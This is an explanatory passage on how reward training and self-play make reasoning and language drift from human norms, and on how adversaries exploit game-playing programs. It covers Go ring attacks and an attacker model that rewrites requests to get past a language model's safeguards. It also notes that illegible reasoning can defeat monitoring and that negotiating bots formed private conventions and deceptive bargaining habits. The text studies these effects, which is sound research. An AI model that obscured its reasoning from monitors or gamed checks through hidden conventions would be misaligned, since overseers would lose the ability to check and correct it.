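Suppose people solve a problem with a plain explanation 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and both lead to the right answer. A model that always answers correctly earns full reward whichever explanation it uses. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as D(human‖model), which is about 4.5 if the model gives the plain explanation 1% of the time and about 13.6 if it does so once in a million times. Drift grows without limit as the plain explanation becomes rarer, even though the reward stays the same.

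Their proof is similar. It mixes the original model with a policy that always produces the reasoning people would be least likely to write and then gives the right answer. As the share of this policy grows, the reward never falls and the drift goes to infinity.

Supervised training limits how far a model can drift. The model learns to predict a fixed set of examples, including their reasoning, so it gets a worse training score if it stops producing that reasoning. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift stays below some finite level as long as the score is no worse than at the start. But that level can be very high, and they acknowledge that a particular supervised model could drift more than one trained for reward.

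They then trained three small base models on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems with written solutions. The models were Llama and Gemma, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen, with 1.5 billion. They gave each model supervised training on the solutions and, separately, reward training on the final answers, with five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs.

To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models read the partial reasoning without the question and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Sullivan and Koller then repeated the test with readers of the same type as the trained model, trained by the same method from different seeds.

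The last two columns show the area between the legibility curves for reward training and supervised training. A negative number means the reward-trained models' reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After supervised training | Legibility to other models | Legibility across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
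| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, even for models of the same type that had trained on the same problems for the same reward. Similarly, separately trained copies of DORA couldn't coordinate with each other. The Llama and Gemma results suggest that a second model trained the same way might not reliably monitor the first.

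Qwen was different because it could already solve many of the problems. Before training, it often gave the right answer, then invented and answered another question, which lowered its score because only the last answer counted. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. They argue that reward causes drift when a model has to discover new behavior, but not when it only has to use an ability it already has.

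Both Llama and Gemma were less accurate after reward training than after supervised training, and weaker models might write worse explanations. To check whether this explained the gap, Sullivan and Koller also compared versions with similar accuracy. The gap remained for Llama (−0.28) and Gemma (−0.18), while Qwen's was +0.01.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. The supervised models all learned to imitate solutions written in a similar style, so their output should be easier to predict. The readers were small language models, not people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which used one of the designs behind this test, notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Reasoning can also make sense line by line but skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in. With only three types of model, Qwen's result could be due to something other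 than its head start.

The drift was mild. In one problem, a man takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. In another, Gemma found how many friends two people had in total by first saying that one of them had twice as many as she really did. These look like words shifting in meaning while the arithmetic still works, but a small model could also be making mistakes.

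Sullivan and Koller compared supervised training with reward training by *DAPO*, which has no KL penalty. They didn't test reward training with a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what one would have done.

### Must a model drift to earn more?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that raising any limit on drift raises the maximum expected reward. They conclude that developers may have to accept increasingly strange reasoning as they train models on harder problems. If so, a KL penalty strong enough to keep reasoning readable would always reduce performance.

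The proof depends on how they define drift, which covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning word for word but gives the right answer more often. Its drift is then:

D(human‖model) = 0.9 × ln( 0.9 / p ) + 0.1 × ln( 0.1 / (1 − p) )

Here p is the model's accuracy. The drift is 0.14 at 99% accuracy and 0.60 at 99.99%. It goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, because the model stops giving wrong answers that people sometimes give. Gaining the last 0.01 points of reward therefore requires unlimited drift, even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same.

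Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They reply that if a model writes the same reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer, but then gives the right answer, the words must have changed their meaning. That fairly describes a model that copies faulty reasoning, but a model could instead replace the faulty reasoning with a correct explanation in plain English. This counts as drift because people rarely write that explanation, but they could still read and check it.

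The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. KL penalties normally use D(model‖human). In that direction, a model that always answers correctly and otherwise copies people has a divergence of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, so a limit of 0.11 would allow full reward in this example. The theorem therefore does not prove that a KL penalty must hurt performance.

Experiments are needed to measure how much performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable, and Sullivan and Koller's experiments don't test this theorem. They note that a model may need only a little drift to perform well on some tasks. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence of a loss, but it reduced performance only slightly in coding, with no clear loss in mathematics. They also question whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, agents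 that stayed closer to English did better at the task.

There is stronger evidence that some unreadable text is useful to the model that writes it. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, which found seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning from leading models. Removing these passages considerably reduced performance. This suggests that they contributed to the answer, although cutting text from the middle of a line of reasoning could also disrupt what follows.

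Strange wording can also appear outside hidden reasoning. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. People can work this out, but it takes more effort than it should.

### Bargaining with a copy again

In 2024, Liao and colleagues used Facebook's game of books, hats and balls to train GPT-3.5, a much more capable language model than the 2017 bots. They used no KL penalty and, in their main experiments, no human dialogues from the game. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate only the dialogues that scored above average.

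They also varied the reward:

reward = own points + w × partner's points

With w = 0, this is the original game. With w = 1, the players share all their points, and with w = −1, each gains exactly what the other loses. Sixty crowd workers were invited to play with the models, for 20 cents a point in the original game and 10 cents in the cooperative one (w = 1). The table shows scores before training and at their highest, and agreement rates before and after all ten rounds. Cooperative scores combine both players' points.

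| Version | Score with a copy | Score with people | Agreements with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (w = 0) | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 | 13.3% to 76.5% |
| Cooperative (w = 1) | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 | 32.7% to 64.0% |

Self-play made the model much better at playing with people, and its language remained usable. Most of the gain came from learning the rules, keeping track of the items and submitting matching proposals. When Liao and colleagues excluded failed negotiations, the model's scores with people in the original game did not improve over the rounds. The 2017 bots already wrote fluent English and reached deals before self-play, so the two sets of gains aren't directly comparable.

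In the original game, the language became narrower, with shorter dialogues and fewer different words. In the cooperative game, dialogues got longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, perhaps because players benefited from sharing all the details.

The model also made fewer false or inconsistent statements. In the original game, the share of messages that GPT-4 judged false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception that appeared in 2017. But GPT-4 checked for lies about an item's value, impossible proposals and broken agreements. A bot that asked for books it didn't want, then gave them up as a concession, could pass all three checks.

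Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and that a model pretrained on text from many people may behave more like a varied group of partners than like a single partner.

The training method may also have helped, because it can only select from dialogues the model already produces. If half the dialogues pass the filter and the model learns to imitate them exactly, each round adds at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to D(new model‖original model) for an entire dialogue, which is a fairly tight limit even without an explicit penalty. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and in early tests with a different learning rate, the model's quality deteriorated badly.

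There were also signs that more self-play could hurt. In one experiment, the model first learned from dialogues written by GPT-4, then trained by self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its score fell from 5.8 to 5.6 with a copy of itself and from 5.8 to 3.6 with people. A model that started with 300 human dialogues fell only from 5.7 to 5.5 with people over the same rounds.

### A private convention in plain English

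The strictly competitive version (w = −1) went wrong in a different way. At the end of the game, each player is supposed to submit the items they will receive, but the model learned to submit the items its partner should receive.

Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that one gets two books and the ball while the other gets a book and both hats. If each player submits the other's share, the two proposals still add up to the full pool, so the game records a valid agreement. If only one does this, both submit the same share and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without an agreement.

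This is the same problem as swapping "cup" and "key", except that here the form of the final proposal took on a new meaning. A check of grammar or vocabulary would not detect it. Liao and colleagues attribute the habit to how few games ended in agreement early on. Because there were so few successful dialogues to imitate, a strategy that happened to appear in some of them could become dominant.

This version is also a two-player zero-sum game, but self-play's guarantee for such games only protects against losing. Both sides score zero if they don't reach a deal, so a bot that never agrees to anything can be safe from losing but still useless to negotiate with.

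### Self-play with a penalty

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes a KL penalty. A single model with 3 billion parameters acts as both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which responds to them. A reward model scores the responses, and the challenger gets a higher reward when those scores are low.

The challenger could succeed by writing gibberish that nobody could answer well. Kuba and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a fixed copy of the original, with preventing this. But some of their runs still eventually turned into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped.

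People write Python, and a model trained on a lot of code can produce it easily, so a high enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty. Kuba and colleagues solved the problem by having the frozen original model rate each exchange for clarity and usefulness on a seven-point scale, and adding that rating to both players' rewards. They then found they could continue training more or less indefinitely. Unlike the KL penalty, the rating measured whether the response made sense as an answer to the request.

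Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, also trained a language model through self-play with a reference model in the objective. The trained model won about 55% of its games against GPT-4 across six board, card and dice games. Win rates like these show that the model learned to play, but they don't measure whether its language changed.

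Lazaridou and colleagues' 2020 picture game is still a better guide to the effect of the penalty itself. Reward training had made the speaker less successful with people, and adding a KL penalty recovered less than half of that loss. The speaker was far smaller than current language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### When pretraining helps

Strong pretraining seems to reduce drift when the model already produces the desired behavior fairly often, because reward can then make that behavior more common without the model having to find a new way to succeed. Qwen's results on the word problems fit this pattern. Liao and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their strictly competitive game, advising self-play only when the initial model has a good chance of succeeding through the strategies its developers want.

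That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 initially reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games in the original and cooperative versions, yet it learned to make deals with people in both. The features shared by the successful games probably mattered as much as their number. If most of those games succeed through ordinary negotiation, a model trained to imitate them will learn to negotiate that way.

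Size alone doesn't prevent drift either. R1-Zero had hundreds of times as many parameters as the models in Sullivan and Koller's experiment, and it still mixed languages. A larger model starts with a better command of human language, but developers also train it longer and on harder problems, so reward can change its writing more.

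## Does staying near human play protect against an opponent trained to win?

An opponent trained to beat one particular agent will use any weakness it can find, including ordinary human ones. The bot trained for points in the 2017 negotiation game exploited the imitation model this way. In two-player zero-sum games, piKL's theoretical guarantee against a worst-case opponent weakens as it keeps a player closer to human play.

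Ignoring human play doesn't protect an agent from exploitation either. Researchers have trained adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs with tricks that wouldn't work on an amateur.

### How λ affects the guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game plan with piKL, their average policies settle into an approximate equilibrium. Neither player can then gain more than ε by switching to another policy, where:

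ε = the larger of the two players' values of λ × ln( 1 / τ_min )

Here τ_min is the probability of the action that a player's anchor policy chooses least often. The formula follows from the penalty because, at piKL's solution, no player can increase its reward minus its penalty by switching policies. The extra reward from switching is therefore at most the extra penalty. The largest possible penalty is λ × ln(1/τ_min), which applies when a player always chooses the anchor's rarest action.

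If that action has a probability of 1%, ε is 0.46 at λ = 0.1 and 0.005 at λ = 0.001. In a game with scores from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.46 is nearly useless, while 0.005 is quite strong. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, piKL will never choose it, so there is no limit.

The theorem concerns what each player could gain by switching. A policy's exploitability is at most the sum of the two players' limits.

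Raising λ therefore weakens piKL's guarantee against exploitation and strengthens its guarantee that the policy stays close to the anchor. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three fields and try to win the most fields. As they raised λ, piKL's policy moved closer to the anchor and became more exploitable. Their anchor gave every division equal probability, so the experiment shows the effect of λ but doesn't measure weaknesses in human play.

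The guarantee covers games with a single round of simultaneous moves, and it is only an upper limit. If the anchor policies already form an equilibrium, even a very large λ does no harm.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses a point if they don't. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. A player who shows heads with probability p can lose an average of up to |2p − 1| points per round to an opponent who knows p.

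Suppose the first player's anchor shows heads 80% of the time and the second player's shows heads half the time. If they show heads with probabilities p and q, piKL's solution satisfies:

p / (1 − p) = 4 × exp( 2(2q − 1) / λ )

q / (1 − q) = exp( −2(2p − 1) / λ )

The 4 is the first anchor's odds of heads to tails.

| Policy | First player's heads | First player's exploitability | Second player's heads | Second player's exploitability |
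|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 80% | 0.60 | 50% | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 67.3% | 0.35 | 33.4% | 0.33 |
| λ = 0.1 | 50.3% | 0.007 | 46.6% | 0.07 |

The first player is better protected when its anchor to human play is weaker. At λ = 0.1, it keeps almost none of the human habit that an adversary could exploit.

The second player's anchor is a perfect, unbiased policy, but using piKL makes the player exploitable. It expects the first player to favor heads, so it shows tails more often. An adversary in the first player's seat can then profit by always showing tails. At λ = 0.1, the second player is about ten times as exploitable as the first. An agent can therefore be exploitable because of what it assumes about people, as well as what it copies from them.

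### Using an opponent's habits safely

Anyone who plans around an opponent's habits takes a similar risk. A first player who shows heads half the time breaks even on average, even against an opponent who shows heads 80% of the time. Showing heads 60% of the time wins an average of 0.12 a round from that opponent, but could lose 0.20 a round to an opponent who anticipates it. Always showing heads raises the average gain to 0.60 and the possible loss to 1.

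*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response to manage this trade-off. The method assumes that the opponent must follow a model of its past behavior in a fraction p of games and may play however it likes in the rest. The player doesn't know which kind of game it is in. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game.

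With p = 0, this is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In between, the opponent's freedom limits how far the player can rely on the model. Against the opponent who shows heads 80% of the time, the response plays heads half the time until p reaches 0.625, because up to that point the opponent can cancel out the habit by showing tails in its free games. Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy can win more against the model than this response without being more exploitable.

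They tested the method on seven programs that play a two-player version of Texas Hold'em poker. They typically used about 5 million hands to model a program, then calculated a best response and a restricted response to the model. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that exploitability would be close to 100, measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 in these units.

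The table gives winnings against three of the programs. The last row gives each policy's average against all seven programs and the near-equilibrium program itself.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted response to this opponent | Best response to this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| Average against all eight | 56 | 43 to 78 | −148 to 3 |

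A60 was a very weak program, but it beat every best response designed for a different opponent. The restricted responses won somewhat less than the best responses against their intended opponents, but did far better against all the others. The trade-off was also more favorable than in matching pennies, because giving up a small amount of winnings greatly reduced exploitability.

Restricted responses also performed better when the opponent model was slightly inaccurate. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their developers had run the same equilibrium algorithm. Against S1239, a best response to S1399 won 75, while a best response to S1239 itself won 106. Restricted responses to S1399 and S1239 won 105 and 111, respectively. An agent that relies on an imitation policy faces the same problem, because people never behave exactly like the model.

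BRBot, which learned a best response to an imitation policy, corresponds roughly to p = 1. DiL-piKL is more cautious because it allows for opponents who care almost entirely about reward. But Cicero then chooses the orders that do best against its predictions, with only a slight pull toward the anchor. In matching pennies, suppose a planner like this wins when the coins match and predicted a 51% chance of heads. It would show heads every time, and an opponent who knew this would win every round. A small λ protects a planner only if the planner also allows for an opponent who reacts to its final choice.

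### Anchoring to an equilibrium

The anchor doesn't have to be human. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, calculate an equilibrium in advance and penalize the player for leaving it. The player maximizes:

expected reward against the observed opponent − α × distance from the equilibrium policy

This has the same form as piKL's objective, with α in place of λ and a distance based on squared differences instead of KL divergence. A strong pull toward human play leaves the agent with people's weaknesses. If the agent is instead pulled strongly toward an equilibrium, its exploitability falls toward zero.

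Farina and colleagues tested this against a fixed opponent whose policy came from stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm early. As they lowered α, the player won more from this opponent but became more exploitable. The method therefore offers a tradeoff similar to that of the restricted Nash response, but uses a penalty instead of a modified game.

Anchoring to an approximate equilibrium requires finding a good one first, which is hard in a large game. An equilibrium anchor also doesn't show which conventions people follow, so it would be a poor choice for a driver who needs to know which side of the road people use.

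### Tricking a superhuman Go program

Self-play, which is meant to approach an equilibrium without human data, can produce extremely strong programs that are still far from one. KataGo learned through self-play and plays well above the level of the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that beat KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program, in more than 97% of games.

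In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary from scratch by having it play against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a beginner would lose every game, they started with early versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved, and then let KataGo search more.

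The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy by changing when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

The second adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before it. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

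The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Giving it more time to search didn't help it beat KataGo. It wins because KataGo badly misjudges one kind of position. Timbers and colleagues also beat a copy of AlphaZero, in 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

### People can copy the trick

A person can learn to use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's games and carried out the attack without computer help. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, Pelrine beat a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

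The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Pelrine did much better against one of them, Leela Zero, winning six of nine games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Similarly, top players found no reliable way to beat DORA in two-player Diplomacy, but a trained adversary did. The failure of human opponents to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Once an adversary finds one, people who understand it can use it themselves.

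### Why patches don't last

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

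*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The table shows how often the strongest attack on each defense won when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defense | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A different network design | 78% |

The first defense was a May 2024 version of KataGo, which had practiced on ring positions for over a year. An earlier version also had a new weakness unrelated to rings. An adversary could get it to give away two stones needlessly, then use the rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. The adversary won 91% of games this way when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

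The second defense made KataGo harder to attack, especially when it searched more, but did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had practiced against, losing only a few percent of games to them. But the last adversary, which used 26% as much computing power as KataGo, found another variation of the attack that worked. A separate adversary using less than 5% as much won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

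The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network to test whether it caused the vulnerability. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but the ring attack beat that too. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two designs and reports a significant reduction in an adversary's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

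They suggest that self-play is a likely cause, since a program playing an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that expose them. They also don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating varied attacks with less computing power, or using a defender that keeps learning while an opponent tries to exploit it. The second option would change the problem, because all these adversaries attacked a frozen defender.

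### Would a human anchor have helped?

Even novices can learn to defend against the ring attack, so keeping KataGo close to human play might have protected it. We can only infer whether it would have, because these experiments attacked programs trained by self-play.

An anchor to human play could help by overriding small errors in the program's estimated chance of winning. Suppose, hypothetically, that people would save a threatened ring 90% of the time, but the program estimates a 98.5% chance of winning if it saves the ring and 99% if it plays elsewhere. KataGo's overconfidence could produce a similar situation. At λ = 0.1, piKL would still save the ring 89.5% of the time. At λ = 0.001, it would save the ring only 5.7% of the time, because the mistaken difference of 0.5 percentage points is five times λ.

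This works only if the anchor policy would save the ring. People can work out that a ring is in danger by looking at the stones around it, but an imitation policy learns from recorded moves. Large rings are probably rare in those records, and versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack had trouble generalizing even with many examples, so an imitation policy might also miss the threat.

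A large λ would also make the program weaker in ordinary play. At λ = 0.1, it would give little weight to differences of a few percentage points in its chance of winning, and those small advantages add up over a game. Jacob and colleagues' Go imitation network lost nearly every game to the same network with a short search added. An adversary could beat such a player just by playing better, without finding a strange trick.

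A human anchor might therefore have fixed this particular weakness but left the program vulnerable to ordinary strong play. A moderate λ might have been better overall, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### Human play and hostile practice partners

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was anchored to human play and also trained against opponents that looked for its weaknesses. It reached expert level in 2019. Its policies started from imitation of human games, and self-play training included a KL penalty for moving away from human play. The penalty's stated purpose, quoted by Jacob and colleagues, was "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity".

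AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing population of current and past agents. The main agents practiced against a wide range of opponents, while other agents, called exploiters, trained to beat the main agents. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents had to practice against that exploiter.

The penalty and the exploiters addressed different problems. StarCraft has so many possible strategies that agents learning without human data might never find some that people use regularly. Human data gave the agents a varied set of strategies, and the penalty discouraged them from abandoning those strategies. Exploiters could then search for ways to beat the main agents, including some that people hadn't tried.

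Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents may be more robust than plain self-play, although it takes more computing power. But in a league, the main agents train only against weaknesses that the exploiter agents find. The nine-round Go defense used a similar method, with one adversary at a time, and a new adversary still defeated it.

### Attackers and defenders in one language model

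*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites a request to get past the model's safeguards, and a defender, which responds. The attacker starts with both harmful and harmless requests. It earns reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

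They prove that in a simplified zero-sum version of this game, a defender at equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could switch to it, and the defender would then do better by plainly refusing, which scores zero. This is the usual zero-sum guarantee, with refusal limiting the defender's losses.

The training also includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. As with piKL, the penalty changes the game, so an equilibrium of the penalized game may not have the same guarantee. The penalty also applies to the attacker, which discourages attacks that the reference model would be unlikely to write. A real attacker faces no such penalty and may try them.

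Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. For models that already had safety training, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. It also generated attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, whose attacks centered on a few themes such as disinformation campaigns.

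These results support training against an opponent that keeps changing, but they don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Good benchmark results are also weaker evidence than holding up against a new adversary trained to beat the finished model, since KataGo's patched versions did well against known attacks but still lost to newly trained adversaries.

### Inheriting human trust

Models trained on human conversations can also pick up habits that an opponent can exploit. Facebook's imitation model gave in to repeated demands, and imitation agents in Diplomacy acted friendlier toward players who wrote to them often.

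Both habits are reasonable among people, but an opponent can repeat demands or send friendly messages without being cooperative. Cicero's protection against such messages came from planning for reward, which can also pull an agent away from human play.

Large language models are similarly vulnerable to trained opponents. In a bargaining game, for example, a small model learned to exploit a much larger frozen one. That result alone doesn't show whether staying closer to human text would have made the larger model easier or harder to exploit.

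To find out, researchers would need to train the same language agent at several anchor strengths, freeze each version, and train a new adversary against each one with equal computing power. None of these experiments makes that comparison. Researchers would also need to measure how each version does with ordinary people, because an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing every deal.

The result would also depend on what the adversary was allowed to write. If it had to stay close to human language, the test would mostly measure weaknesses to persuasion and bluffing. If it could send any text, it might win with strings of characters that no person would write. Human data contains few examples of how to respond to such messages, so even a strong anchor to human play might give the agent little guidance.
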